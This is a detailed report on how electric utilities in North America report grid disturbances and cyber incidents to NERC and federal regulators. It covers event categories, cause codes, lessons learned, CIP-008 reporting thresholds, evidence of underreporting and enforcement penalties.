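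The Department of Energy acted first, adding a criterion to its form for losses of 500 megawatts or more from inverter-based plants. The American Public Power Association, a trade body for publicly owned utilities, reported this change along with clearer instructions. The loss must last more than 30 minutes and occur at a common point of connection, so the criterion would probably miss a brief loss spread over many plants. The department does not seem to have revised the form in 2025 or 2026, and the form's current approval runs to 31 May 2027.

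NERC's answer, EOP-004-5, requires the balancing authority to add up the output of all these plants before and after a disturbance and compare any loss within 30 seconds with a threshold for its interconnection. The standard won 91% of the weighted industry vote, according to the *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard* (2026) by IESO, Ontario's grid operator. NERC's board adopted it on 17 June 2026. Coyne's *Standards Update* (2026) reports that FERC approved it on 10 August, five years after the Texas disturbances.

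Companies do not have to follow it yet. The draft schedule in NERC's *Implementation Plan* (2024) allowed about two years after approval, so it would take effect on 1 October 2028 if the final version kept that interval. Until then, NERC will learn of many solar losses mainly through its event analysis programme, which has a threshold of 500 megawatts. *August 2026 NERC Update* (Henry, 2026) reports that NERC is reviewing that threshold this year.

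## How an event is categorised, analysed and shared

After a company sends its mandatory notification, the slower analysis of the event follows a NERC guideline. NERC calls this analysis voluntary in a footnote to its *Electric Reliability Organization Event Analysis Process* (2019). No reliability standard requires it, but other rules and calls from regional staff make it hard for a company to decline.

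The 2019 text is version 4.0, which took effect on 1 January 2020. NERC has since moved to version 5.0, and ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) links to it. Texas RE's 2024 training material has the same six steps as version 4.0 but one stricter ranking, with a control centre's complete loss of its ability to monitor or control the grid moved from category 1 to category 2. The other thresholds below are those of version 4.0.

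### The six steps

The company assesses the event, proposes a category from 1 to 5 and tells its Regional Entity, though often the Regional Entity gets in touch first. WECC, the Regional Entity for the west of the continent, reads the mandatory notifications and NERC's daily report, watches grid-monitoring tools, and contacts a company when it learns of an event that might qualify.

The second step is a planning meeting or call, if the Regional Entity or NERC thinks one is needed. The participants confirm the category, decide how deep the analysis should go, assign roles and set dates. They also settle which data the company must keep and which information is confidential.

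In the third step, the company writes a brief report, which NERC expects for every event that fits a category. WECC wants a draft within 10 days of the event and a final version within 20. Between the two versions, WECC's experts question the company about the details.

The fourth step, a full event analysis report, applies to events in category 3 and above, and the Regional Entity may ask for one after a smaller event. The company, a group of affected companies or a team chosen at the planning meeting writes it. It covers the sequence of events, the causes, the corrective actions and anything that went well. NERC's *Attributes of a Quality Event Analysis Report* (2015) advises writers to explain their charts in the text and to include diagrams of equipment outside the regulated grid if a reader needs them to understand the event.

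If the rest of the industry could learn from the event, the fifth step is to draft a short public document called a "lesson learned". In the sixth step, NERC and the Regional Entity review the reports and close the event, and the Regional Entity tells the company. NERC and regional staff then assign cause codes, which are standard labels for what went wrong.

### Five categories and three invented events

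An event goes into the highest category whose conditions it meets. These are some of the thresholds:

| Category | Load or generation lost | Size of an unintended island | Another example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A whole plant of three or more generators, 500 to 1,999 megawatts | 100 to 999 megawatts | A control centre's monitoring badly impaired for 30 minutes |
| 2 | 300 megawatts of firm load for more than 15 minutes | 1,000 to 4,999 megawatts | A nuclear plant loses all outside power |
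| 3 | 2,000 megawatts or more | 5,000 to 10,000 megawatts | Florida separates from the Eastern Interconnection without losing load |
| 4 | 5,001 to 9,999 megawatts | More than 10,000 megawatts | |
| 5 | 10,000 megawatts or more | | |

The western blackout of August 1996, which cut off about 28,000 megawatts, would have been a category 5 event nearly three times over.

Suppose lightning causes a short circuit on a transmission line, and solar farms 50 miles away, which have no fault of their own, cut their output by 600 megawatts because their controls react to the dip in voltage. This is a category 1 event under item 1i, which covers losses of 500 megawatts or more from inverter-connected plants that did not have a fault themselves. It calls for a brief report. But the version of EOP-004 now in force doesn't require anyone to notify NERC, because 600 megawatts is far below its threshold for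 lost generation.

Now suppose a transformer fire cuts off 350 megawatts of firm load for 20 minutes. Firm load is demand that the supplier has committed to serve without interruption. The loss is over 300 megawatts and lasts more than 15 minutes, so the event belongs in category 2. It calls for a brief report too, and this time notification is mandatory. If operators had cut off the same customers on purpose to protect the grid, the company would still have to notify NERC, because the threshold for deliberate load shedding is 100 megawatts. But the event would not meet the category 2 condition, which covers only unintended losses.

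Finally, suppose a substation failure disconnects several gas plants at once, cutting 2,300 megawatts of generation. This is a category 3 event, and the companies involved should expect to produce a full report. An event of about this size occurred near Odessa, Texas, on 4 June 2022, when several solar farms and conventional plants lost a combined 2,555 megawatts. NERC's *Quick Reference Guide* lists it under category 3.

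These rankings measure the effect on the grid, so a serious mistake that happened to do little damage may rank below an ordinary storm. NERC partly allows for this by letting the planning team order more or less analysis than the category suggests, depending on how much it thinks can be learned from the event. After severe weather, companies can focus on restoring power, and for events in category 3 and above, the Regional Entity works out with them whether more analysis would be useful.

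### Category 0

NERC also encourages companies to report significant events that fall outside the five categories. It files these as "unqualified or category 0". Many near misses would be filed this way. For example, an engineer might find a dangerous relay setting before it causes trouble. This meets none of the thresholds, but other companies may have the same setting.

The handling of category 0 events varies a great deal. WECC ordinarily logs and closes them, but Texas RE groups "unusual situations" in category 0 with the largest events, as cases for which NERC and FERC lead the team and issue formal requests for information. The label therefore means that an event fell outside the thresholds, and gives very little indication of how seriously anyone took it.

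A company can also offer a lesson without any event analysis. NERC suggests subjects such as equipment problems that other companies may also have, unusual operating procedures and gaps in training.

### Keeping the evidence

Recorders at power plants and substations overwrite old data, and NERC has lost evidence about solar disturbances this way. For events in category 3 or higher, the Regional Entity sends a data retention hold, a formal order to preserve the relevant records, if it or NERC thinks one is necessary. Federal regulations require grid users, owners and operators to hand over data on request, so this part of the process has legal force, though the rest is voluntary.

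The hypothetical solar event above, however, would be only category 1, so it would not automatically trigger a formal hold. The people on the planning call would have to decide whether to ask for one. If the call took place two weeks after the event, some of the recordings might already be gone.

NERC can also take over an analysis. Its president may decide that any event warrants a NERC-level analysis, and a Regional Entity may request one. The procedures that NERC (2014) adopted for major blackouts have four phases, beginning with an assessment of the situation, and NERC tells its staff not to follow them blindly. When a government agency opens a formal review with NERC, the agency and NERC's executives agree on who will investigate and the scope of the investigation.

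### How voluntary the analysis is

A company that has just lost 2,300 megawatts of generation has little real choice about taking part in the voluntary process. It has already had to notify NERC, and the grid operator saw the loss. Regional staff will call the company; ReliabilityFirst, for example, promises that one of its staff will contact whoever files a notification. NERC's guideline even describes the full report as "required" for events in category 3 and above. If the company refuses to write one, NERC can demand the data and run the inquiry itself.

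Companies also have incentives to take part in event analysis. Texas RE describes its process as a "non-criticizing approach", and a company that takes part gets to explain its own decisions. However, WECC's auditors screen brief reports for possible violations, which gives companies a reason to write them carefully.

Companies have much more choice about whether to report smaller events, especially failures inside a control room. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations* discusses partial failures of energy management systems, the software operators use to monitor and control the grid. EOP-004-4 requires notification only when a control centre has completely lost monitoring or control for 30 minutes. Losing part of the software for that long can still be a category 1 event, but companies are asked to report it only under the voluntary process. NERC warned that the standard's narrower wording,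 in force since April 2019, might change companies' views on whether they needed to report partial failures.

This is a significant gap, because the failure at FirstEnergy in August 2003 began as a partial one, with the alarms stopping while the operators could still see and control much of their system. A similar failure today, caught before it did harm, would probably not require notification, and NERC might hear of it only if the company chose to report it.

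### How solar and wind thresholds were added

NERC's older thresholds suited large power plants that fail one at a time. If a single 600-megawatt generator breaks down, the event usually fits no category. A sudden drop of 600 megawatts across many solar farms is more worrying, because the farms should have kept running through a brief disturbance and a fault in a different place might make many more of them stop.

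NERC addressed this by adding item 1i to the event analysis guideline. The item covers only plants whose own control systems cut their output in response to a voltage or frequency disturbance. NERC also clarified that inverter-connected plants count towards the larger losses in categories 3 and 4.

According to NERC's *EOP-004-5 Technical Rationale* (2023), the team drafting the mandatory standard then adopted the same 500-megawatt figure to be consistent with category 1i. Companies had reported few such losses under that category, so the drafters did not expect the standard to produce too many reports. They left out losses caused by clouds, calm weather or fuel shortages, and rejected a threshold set as a percentage of local generating capacity. According to NERC's *EOP-004-5 Technical Rationale* (2024), in the following year's draft they also decided against counting the affected plants,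 because a balancing authority might not know the number before the deadline.

The voluntary programme therefore let NERC test a threshold before it became mandatory. The programme was also easier to change than the mandatory standard, which needed industry ballots and FERC's consent. NERC's Operating Committee maintained the programme's guideline, asking the industry for comments, and version 4.0 took effect three weeks after its approval.

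### Cause codes

Event reports are hard to search for patterns when engineers describe causes in their own words. Cause codes solve this by giving each cause a seven-character label with three levels of detail. In Texas RE's example, A2B6C04, "A2" means a problem with equipment or material, "B6" means the item was defective, failed or contaminated, and "C04" means it had reached the end of its normal life. The other first-level codes cover design, human performance, management, communication, training and "other".

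An event can have several codes. Texas RE works through a case in which lightning hits a line between stations A and B. The relays on that line disconnect it, as they should. But relays on two neighbouring lines disconnect those as well, although neither line has a fault. The three failures get separate codes:

| Failure | Root cause | Contributing causes |
|---|---|---|
| Lightning short-circuits line A–B | Weather (A7B1C01) | |
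| Relays at station C wrongly trip line A–C | Too little information to determine the cause (AZB1C02) | Setting too sensitive (A1B2C01) |
| Backup relay at station B wrongly trips line B–D | Wiring wrong in the design (A1B2C03) | Reviewer missed the error (A1B4C01); start-up tests missed it (A2B3C01) |

Recording only "lightning" as the cause would not have helped the company, since it cannot prevent storms. The codes for line B–D are the most useful, because they show that a design error got past both a reviewer and the tests before the relay went into service. The company could improve its design, review and testing. On line A–C, the investigators could see that the setting was too sensitive but not why it had been chosen, because the engineer who worked it out in 2002 had retired and left no record of the reasoning. They coded the root cause as unknown, which is more honest than guessing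 and may prompt the company to keep better records.

At WECC, at least three experts read the report and propose codes separately before they meet to discuss them. This presumably makes them less likely to all adopt the first opinion they hear.

The codes are only as good as the analysis behind them. Texas RE distinguishes a failure mode, the way a fault shows itself, from a failure mechanism, the physical process that produced it. If dirt stops a relay's contacts from closing, the failure to close is the mode and the dirt is the mechanism. Texas RE notes that 60% of cause analyses stopped at the mode. It also says that ageing is not a cause but a catch-all for slow mechanisms that engineers could often detect, although its own example of a cause code is "end of life failure".

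ReliabilityFirst found similar weaknesses in a separate database, where companies record every time protective equipment works incorrectly. Seventeen per cent of the cases had an unknown or miscellaneous cause. Reviewers sent comments each quarter, but companies often chose not to correct their entries, or forgot to update them after finding the root cause.

Even so, sorting events by type can reveal problems that no single report would. NERC's *MRC Presentations* describes how NERC staff noticed about 15 events in which workers had accidentally left equipment in an abnormal state after maintenance. When the companies involved checked the rest of their equipment, they found many more cases, and NERC sent the whole industry an alert about the problem.

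### Who may read the reports

NERC restricts access to event reports because they can contain material that would help an attacker or embarrass a company. NERC and the Regional Entities must treat information as confidential if a company marks it that way, and they give extra protection to details of critical energy infrastructure. But by taking part, a US company accepts that its reports may go to government authorities that ask for them.

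Most event reports never become public. Texas RE does not publish the brief reports on smaller events. In the western region, only people who have signed a non-disclosure agreement can read them, according to WECC's *Event Analysis & Brief Reports*, though anyone can read the lessons learned. Cause-code reports also carry a disclaimer that nobody may use them for compliance monitoring or enforcement, and WECC's event analysts do not pass them to the staff who oversee companies.

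Outside researchers can therefore study the lessons NERC chose to publish, but cannot check them against most of the reports they came from.

### What a lesson learned contains

The company usually drafts the lesson from a template, and technical groups and NERC staff review it before NERC posts it. Texas RE's sample has a title and lists the kinds of company that should read it. It then states the problem, details what happened, describes the company's response and ends with advice for others. It does not name the company. NERC has published every lesson since 2010. NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026) announced two more on 25 June, one about a control-system failover and the other about a loss of telecommunications after poor oversight of a contractor.

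For example, NERC's *Lessons Learned Quick Reference Guide* summarises a lesson from September 2022 about a company that had installed antivirus software on the servers running its energy management system. Certain updates to the software's list of known malware activated a hidden flaw that locked up the servers, and the operators lost the use of the system. The company's test servers had not shown the problem because they handled far less file traffic than the live ones, where routine processes and backups gave the software many more chances to jam on a file.

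The obvious precaution, testing updates under a realistic load, applies to far more than this one product. But a utility reading the summary would also want to know whether it owned the same antivirus software, which the summary does not name. NERC tells writers to leave out vendor-specific information unless they have coordinated it with the vendor. In another 2022 lesson, several companies lost their energy management systems while installing a database. The summary says they all had the same supplier but does not name it. Confidentiality probably makes companies more willing to share, but in these cases it keeps other customers from learning the fact that would be most useful to them.

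Control Global's *Why won't NERC identify control system incidents as being cyber-related?* accuses NERC of playing down cyber incidents in the wording of its 2025 lessons, including one on communication failures between control centres. According to PJM's summary of that lesson in *NERC Lessons Learned* (2025), one of the failures began when maintenance on a backup power supply took down a firewall. This was a computer failure without an attacker, so the dispute is partly about what "cyber" means. Still, a reader who searched the lessons for cyber incidents could easily miss it.

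### Alerts

Companies have to look for a lesson learned, but NERC sends alerts to them directly, by email. ReliabilityFirst's *NERC Alert* sets out three levels:

| Level | Name | What recipients must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Industry Advisory | Nothing; it is for information |
| 2 | Recommendation to Industry | Respond to NERC |
| 3 | Essential Action | Acknowledge and respond to NERC; NERC's board must approve the alert first |

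Companies must respond to level 2 and 3 alerts, but they don't have to carry out the recommended actions. In a level 3 alert of May 2026, NERC (2026) told companies that they "should consider" a list of Essential Actions. Under Rule 810 of NERC's Rules of Procedure, they had to acknowledge the alert by 11 May and report what they were doing about it by 3 August. A company that reported doing nothing would apparently have complied with Rule 810, though its inaction would have been on record.

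Recipients do not always answer alerts promptly, even when they are required to. In March 2023, NERC issued a level 2 alert asking the owners of solar plants for data. So few replied that it extended the deadline by a month, according to its *Inverter-Based Resource Performance Issues* (2023).

Level 3 alerts are rare. According to the trade publication Utility Dive, NERC issued the first in 2023, after power plants had failed in three severe winter storms in five years. NERC listed eight essential actions and required answers to questions about preparations for the next winter. Utility Dive reports that another Level 3 alert, in 2025, concerned inverter-connected plants, and that the May 2026 alert concerned data centres, which can suddenly stop drawing power when the grid voltage dips. One recommendation in the 2026 alert is that transmission operators install fault recorders to capture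 how data centres behave during a disturbance.

Data centres are not registered entities, so NERC cannot require them to answer an alert or report an event. It has to work through the utilities that supply them. NERC's *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026), a non-binding guideline from the same month, recommends that utilities require large customers to provide data for event analysis as a condition of connecting to the grid. NERC is also revising its registration criteria to deal with these customers.

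## Incidents that the reports missed

NERC can analyse an event and share its lessons only if it knows the event happened. Researchers and regulators have compared companies' reports with other records from the same years to check how often NERC learns of events. The most striking gap they found was in reports of cyber incidents.

When incidents go unreported because a rule is too narrow, regulators can broaden it. But a broader rule won't help if nobody has detected the intrusion, and a company that interpreted the old rule in its own favour can do the same with the new one. Audits can help distinguish these causes, which comparing incident totals seldom does.

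### Two years with nothing to report

Companies report cyber incidents under CIP-008, one of NERC's critical infrastructure protection standards. They send the reports to the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), the security centre that NERC runs for the industry. E-ISAC's chief executive told Congress in *Testimony of Michael Ball* (2025) that the centre shares information with more than 1,900 member and partner organisations.

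NERC counted no reportable cyber incidents in 2015 or 2016. FERC compared this with two other records for 2016 in *Cyber Security Incident Reporting Reliability Standards* (2018), better known as Order No. 848. The Department of Energy received reports of four cyber incidents on its disturbance form, two of them suspected attacks and two actual ones. ICS-CERT, a federal team that helps companies with attacks on industrial control systems, responded to 59 incidents in the energy sector.

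The three counts measure different things. ICS-CERT's count of 59 also covered oil and gas companies, and ICS-CERT published no separate figure for electricity. The Department of Energy's form uses its own definition of a cyber event. So the comparison suggests that NERC's record was incomplete, but it can't show how many incidents were missing.

The old standard's wording largely explains why companies reported no incidents. NERC defined a cyber security incident broadly, as a malicious act or suspicious event that compromised the defences around a control system, disrupted the system, or attempted either. But companies had to report only incidents that had "compromised or disrupted one or more reliability tasks". Reliability tasks are the jobs a company does to keep the grid stable, such as balancing generation and load.

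Suppose an intruder stole an engineer's password, got through the firewall and spent three weeks copying diagrams of the control network. Operators could still see and control everything, so no reliability task was disrupted, and on the usual reading of the rules the company had nothing to report. Other utilities would have received no warning from the company, even if the same intruder was trying passwords at their control centres.

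EnergySec, an industry security group, read the rule differently. It told FERC that "compromise" did not require harm, and that an attacker who had gained the ability to disrupt a system had already compromised it. On that reading, the company with the stolen password should have filed a report. California has since faced a similar question about how to read the threshold in its AI law.

NERC had already written in its 2017 reliability report that a count of zero incidents did not necessarily mean the risk was low. FERC quoted NERC's statement that mandatory reporting "does not create an accurate picture of cyber security risk". NERC recommended including near misses, meaning incidents that had no consequences but might be precursors to something worse.

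### What Order 848 changed

In July 2018, FERC ordered NERC to make companies report attempted as well as successful attacks on the electronic boundary around important control systems or on the equipment that guards it. That equipment includes firewalls, login servers and intrusion detection systems. FERC described an attempt as an unauthorised effort to gain access, or other confirmed suspicious activity.

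Each report had to cover the attack's actual or intended effect on the company's operations, the attacker's method, and how far the attacker got or tried to get. FERC took these fields from those the Department of Homeland Security already used across industries, so that analysts could compare incidents.

FERC left the exact deadlines to NERC but suggested that companies report malware inside the boundary within an hour, failed attempts at access within 8 to 24 hours, and other suspicious activity monthly. The reports would go to ICS-CERT and the E-ISAC, but not to FERC. NERC would file a public summary each year that did not identify the companies.

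New York's utility regulator pointed out that a yearly summary would come too late for states to make sure companies fixed their problems, and asked for the reports themselves. FERC replied that states could seek more information from the companies they regulate.

NERC agreed with most of this but wanted to collect the information through a standing data request, which it could issue and revise faster than a reliability standard. FERC insisted on a standard because NERC cannot penalise a company for ignoring a data request and does not regularly audit the responses, so it might never learn that a company had left something out. FERC also thought that quick revision mattered little, because it did not expect the reporting criteria to need changing.

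### The warning about too many reports

Many companies told FERC that reports of attempts would bury the useful information. ITC, a transmission company, wrote that any system with a public internet address faces a steady stream of phishing emails, malware and attempts to get past the firewall, nearly all of them hopeless. EnergySec said that most failed logins are harmless and that there are far too many to justify mandatory reporting. It also thought that deciding what counted as an attempt would be "highly subjective".

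Idaho Power said that paperwork would take staff away from defending the systems. Two utility associations feared that a mandatory rule would weaken the voluntary sharing of threat information, because companies would turn their attention to compliance.

FERC answered that these systems should be separate from a company's ordinary business network, so they should see much less of this traffic. Another security standard already required companies to log failed logins, so reporting them would add little work. Slower deadlines for minor incidents would reduce the burden further. FERC also said that nobody had given a compelling reason why a mandatory rule would displace voluntary sharing.

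FERC agreed that NERC needed to define an attempt clearly, and left the definition to the industry's drafting process. Another group, Resilient Societies, had warned that companies might not treat a malware infection as reportable even under the broader rule. FERC disagreed, saying that malware would count as an attempted compromise.

### Seventeen reports in five years

NERC submitted the revised standard, CIP-008-6, in March 2019, FERC approved it that June, and it took effect on 1 January 2021. Companies have an hour to report an actual compromise after deciding that one has occurred, and until the end of the next calendar day to report an attempt. These are the reports that the E-ISAC has received:

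| Year | Reports under CIP-008-6 |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 2 |
| 2022 | 8 |
| 2023 | 3 |
| 2024 | 3 |
| 2025 | 1 |

The figures up to 2024 come from NERC's *2024 Annual Report on Cyber Security Incidents* (2025). The 2025 figure of one report, the fewest in any year on record, comes from RTO Insider's *NERC* (2026). The yearly number of reportable incidents was still zero, because none of the first 16 reports described an incident serious enough to meet the standard's definition.

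None of the attackers described in companies' three reports from 2024 got into a control system. In one report, a company received 20 alerts about failed logins with the same username from internet addresses in Wyoming and Florida. Another described two waves of password guessing about a month apart, the second of which locked around 20 users out of their accounts. In the third, a foreign address scanned a control network for weaknesses until the firewall blocked it.

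Companies had predicted a surge in reports, which never came. This does not prove them wrong, because NERC never imposed the kind of rule they feared. CIP-008-6 leaves each company to define what counts as an attempt.

According to NERC's *Project 2022-05 Modifications to CIP-008 Reporting Threshold*, the number of reports had not materially changed from the old standard to the new one. A small number would also make sense if few attackers ever reach these networks, as FERC had expected, but the lack of change was odd for a rule meant to add a whole class of incidents, and NERC looked for the reason.

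### How companies defined an attempt

In late 2021 NERC and the Regional Entities began studying how companies were applying the new standard, partly through a questionnaire for about 30 of them. According to NERC's *CIP-008 Reporting Threshold* (2023), the study found that the standard allowed subjective criteria for what counted as an attempt, and that most companies also gave their staff some discretion.

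NERC's *Consideration of Comments* (2023) notes that some companies had defined attempts in a way that would never require them to report one. Such a company could follow its own written procedure exactly and still report none of the incidents that Order 848 was meant to add.

NERC published the criteria that nine unnamed companies used to decide which attempts to report. One would report even a single alert once staff confirmed that it was an attempt to compromise. Another relied on "accumulated knowledge and professional expertise" to decide. A third considered failed access attempts from an unexpected network address low-risk and didn't report them unless they persisted. One company might therefore report the 20 failed logins from Wyoming and Florida while another only logged them. The total number of reports is a poor measure of how often attackers try to get in.

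FERC's auditors found companies that had discovered malware and not reported it, and FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2023) describes four cases:

- One company's response plan did not treat security alerts in its logs as possible incidents. When malware appeared in the logs, nobody activated the plan.
- Another company's plan did cover the malware that its antivirus software found on a control system. Staff decided that the system was not compromised, because it was isolated and the malware could not contact the attacker's server.
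- A third company found malicious code in a control system's recycle bin, where it would do nothing unless a person ran it. The company concluded that it had nothing to report.
- The fourth found malware from a major campaign on a less critical system. It did not report it because there had been no outage.

In each case, FERC's staff concluded that the company should have filed a report. The first failure was mainly due to a bad procedure, but in the other three cases people knew about the malware and decided not to report it. The audits do not show whether they honestly misread the standard or wanted to avoid attention from regulators. NERC's drafting team called the reasoning in the isolated-system and recycle-bin cases "unreasonable interpretations".

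Not reporting the recycle-bin case is easier to defend than not reporting the isolated-system one, since deleted code that nobody runs does no damage. But the code had somehow reached a control system, and another company may have received it the same way. That possibility is the reason to report near misses, whether or not the first company was in danger.

The fourth company's excuse closely resembled the pre-2021 test, under which an attack counted only if it interfered with the company's work. A separate reporting rule for less critical systems covers incidents that "compromised or disrupted" a system performing a reliability task. FERC's staff counted the presence of malware as a compromise even though the system kept running, much as EnergySec had argued in 2018.

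The audits were not public and covered only "several" companies, so nobody can work out from them what share of incidents go unreported. FERC also counted 19 violations of the rules on cyber incident plans and reports filed between 2017 and 2021. Some of these may concern a defective plan rather than an unreported incident, so nobody can work out the share from them either.

In July 2022, only 18 months after CIP-008-6 took effect, NERC proposed to set a minimum definition of an attempt. FERC had expected that the criteria would not need changing, which was one of the arguments for using a standard instead of a data request. That expectation turned out to be wrong. Some companies opposed the change in the comments that NERC (2022) published. Sunflower Electric Power objected to any minimum threshold for attempts, and another company complained that NERC had not released the study behind the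 proposal. According to NERC's *Standards Announcement* (2025), more than three years after the proposal, NERC was still seeking members for the drafting team and the project had not been identified as a high priority.

### Intruders nobody noticed

A better definition would not help with attacks that companies fail to detect. The company with malware on its less critical system recognised the malicious traffic only because it had learned what to look for from a NERC alert and a notice from the federal cybersecurity agency. Such warnings depend partly on reports from other victims, so each unreported infection can make the next one a little harder to find.

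*NERC cybersecurity incident reporting is obscuring the truth* (Control Global, 2023) describes an older case that lasted longer. Joe Weiss, the engineer who wrote it, has argued for years that the industry undercounts cyber incidents. Weiss wrote that in 2018, unauthorised users had access for seven months to an internet-connected device that controlled substation equipment before anyone noticed. Someone had posted the device's address and login details on a Russian-based site. Even after the discovery, the incident was not reportable, because the substation ranked as a low-impact facility.

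For its more critical systems, a company must log security events and review at least a sample of them every 15 days. A review catches an intrusion only if the log records it and the reviewer recognises it. Regulators can audit whether the reviews took place, but they cannot count the intrusions the reviewers missed.

### Whether a broken clock is a cyber incident

Weiss's larger complaint is about how NERC describes known failures. In 2025, NERC published a lesson about a failed satellite-based clock. When staff replaced it, the time settings ended up wrong, and operators lost the ability to monitor and control their part of the grid. NERC did not call this a cyber incident. Weiss argued in Control Global that it was one, as was that year's communication failure between control centres, because in both cases electronic communication failed and systems became unavailable.

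He also compared NERC's eight reports for 2022 with the Department of Energy's data for that year. In the department's data, he counted 10 cyberattacks and 35 complete losses of monitoring or control that lasted at least 30 minutes at staffed control centres. He asked how NERC could have found no problems on control networks despite those 35 losses.

The 35 are easy to explain. CIP-008 covers malicious acts and suspicious events, but a control centre can also lose its view of the grid because of a bad software update or a failed power supply. Those failures belong in a disturbance report, and the Department of Energy's form had recorded them. The ten cyberattacks are harder to explain. One affected a utility's grid operations in several states, according to Weiss, and another affected 80,000 customers. Some may have hit local distribution systems or business networks, which CIP-008 does not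 cover, but the totals do not show how many.

Definitions from two federal agencies support Weiss's. In Control Global's *Identifying control system cyber incidents requires expertise not readily available*, he quotes one from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, that covers events "whether resulting from malicious activity or not". The Christian Science Monitor's *How cyberattacks can be overlooked in America's most critical sectors* describes a similarly broad definition from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Weiss also argues that the Stuxnet malware showed a skilled attacker can make an attack look like an equipment fault. If engineers look for an attacker only after someone has called an event "cyber", they may never look.

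In 2015 The Christian Science Monitor reported that Weiss had almost 400 incidents in his database. By November 2022 he was claiming more than 17 million, according to Energy Central's *More than 17 million control system cyber incidents*, including diesel cars that manufacturers had programmed to cheat on emissions tests. His definition puts those cars in the same total as attacks on substations, so the total doesn't help anyone judge the threat to the grid.

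Whether an incident was malicious also affects how quickly it should be reported. Someone who attacks one utility may attack another the same afternoon, so an hour's delay can do harm. A badly configured clock threatens only companies that might make the same mistake, and they can probably wait for a lesson learned. Weiss concedes in Control Global's *Government and industry can't recognize* that no definition is universally accepted. He also says people have made the opposite error, mistaking a 2021 incident at a water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, for a cyberattack.

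He therefore has a stronger case against NERC's wording than against its count. NERC could label the clock failure as a cyber problem that involved no attacker, which would help security staff find it, and still keep such failures out of its figures for attacks.

Weiss also reported that former FERC staff, whom he did not name, had told him privately that companies and NERC redefine incidents to escape reporting, regulation and liability. Four months later, NERC published its finding that some companies' definitions of an attempt would never produce a report. This confirms part of the staff's account, but not the motive.

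### Blackouts in one database and not the other

Outages that cut power to 50,000 customers are missing from the official records, even though a utility is unlikely to overlook them the way it might overlook malware on a server. *Understanding Bulk Power Reliability* (Fisher, Eto and LaCommare, 2012) compared the disturbance reports that companies sent to NERC and to the Department of Energy between 2000 and 2009, excluding 2008 because NERC had not released its data for that year.

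They looked at events in the continental United States that cut off at least 50,000 customers or 300 megawatts of firm load, and matched the two sets of records by date and by the utility's name or location. They expected any event that met either threshold in one database to appear in the other.

Events in one set of records were often missing from the other. In 2004, 34 events in NERC's data were missing from the department's, and 12 in the department's data were missing from NERC's. The overlap grew over the decade, from one or two shared events a year at the start to 22 in 2009. But in 2009, nine of the 31 events that companies had reported to the department were missing from NERC's records, even though companies by then had to send NERC every report they made to the department.

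When both databases included an event, they often disagreed about it. In one case, one database showed 8,110 customers without power and the other 88,110, probably because of a typing error. Some start times differed by exactly 12 hours, which suggests someone had misread a 24-hour clock.

These errors affect the statistics. When the researchers calculated how many interruptions the average American customer had in a year, the results from the two databases differed by as much as 54%. For the average time without power, the difference reached 192%. Neither database was consistently higher, so a researcher could not correct for the gap by assuming that one always undercounted.

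Some of the inaccuracy arose because first reports were written quickly. Fisher and colleagues also compared first reports with NERC's later, more detailed studies of 13 events from 2000 to 2002. Whenever both gave figures, the later study revised at least one of them. For one short circuit, the reported number of customers affected rose 22%, from 234,000 to 284,671. The recorded time of power restoration changed by between 29 minutes and nearly two and a half hours.

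Different criteria may explain some of the missing events, because companies reported to NERC voluntarily for most of the period and NERC had no specific rule about 50,000 customers until 2007. But a narrow rule is not a good explanation for the nine events missing in 2009, and the companies had noticed those events, since they had already reported them to the department. Someone may have decided that one report was enough or forgotten the second, or NERC may have lost it.

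Department staff told the researchers that reports to the department rose sharply in 2007, when NERC's reporting rule became mandatory. The department's own form was already mandatory, but the department had few resources to enforce it and did not know how many events went unreported. If the staff were right that NERC's rule caused the rise, many companies had been ignoring a legal duty to report until a second regulator with the power to fine them imposed a similar one.

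The rise also makes it harder to tell whether the grid has become more reliable. Several researchers had concluded from these databases that large blackouts were becoming more frequent. Fisher and colleagues pointed out that better reporting would produce the same trend even if the grid had not changed. One paper had assumed that NERC's records included every significant cascading failure because regulation required that they be reported. Another had found that the median interruption affected one customer in Canada and 67,765 in the United States, and underreporting is the most likely explanation for much of that difference.

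To avoid delaying the emergency reports, they proposed a separate mandatory report for the historical record, due weeks after the event, when companies would have had time to check their figures. The Department of Energy has since extended the deadline for its final report from 48 hours to 72.

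## What enforcement records show about penalties and paperwork

Department of Energy staff thought companies reported more disturbances after 2007 because NERC could now fine them. In practice, NERC fines few companies. NERC and the Regional Entities received 863 possible violations of reliability standards in the first half of 2025, according to NERC's *Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Program and Organization Registration and Certification Program Mid-Year* (2025). More than 90% of the cases they processed in that period posed only a minimal risk to the grid, and such cases normally end without a penalty.

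### How violations come to light

Companies find most violations themselves. In the first half of 2025, their own checks caught nearly 80% of those reported. Regional Entities find others through scheduled audits, which check a company against a selection of standards, and spot checks, which cover fewer standards. They also conduct investigations, usually after a disturbance or a complaint.

NERC treats a large number of self-reports as a sign that companies are good at catching their own mistakes. That is plausible, but so many self-reports could also mean that regulators find little on their own. WECC's *Oversight Trends Update* (2026) gives other reasons why self-reports rise or fall, such as new versions of standards and faults in a compliance programme shared by several related companies.

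The number of violations also depends on the kind of rule. RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026) reports that five cyber standards accounted for more than 800 violations that year. The most-reported standard outside the cyber rules, which covers the maintenance of relays and other protective equipment, accounted for 89. The cyber standards require frequent routine tasks, such as installing security patches and removing former staff's access. A utility with thousands of devices has thousands of chances to miss a deadline, so a high count does not necessarily mean it is careless.

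### How a violation becomes a penalty

Each requirement has a risk factor, which rates how much breaking it could harm the grid, and severity levels, which measure how badly a company missed it. Regional staff use both to calculate a penalty, then adjust it for the company's history and conduct.

Staff also judge how much danger the particular violation posed. That judgement largely decides which of four procedures they use:

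| Procedure | Usual risk | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance exception | Minimal | None |
| Find, Fix, Track and Report | Minimal or moderate | None |
| Spreadsheet notice of penalty | Minimal or moderate | Possible |
| Full notice of penalty | Mostly serious | Usual |

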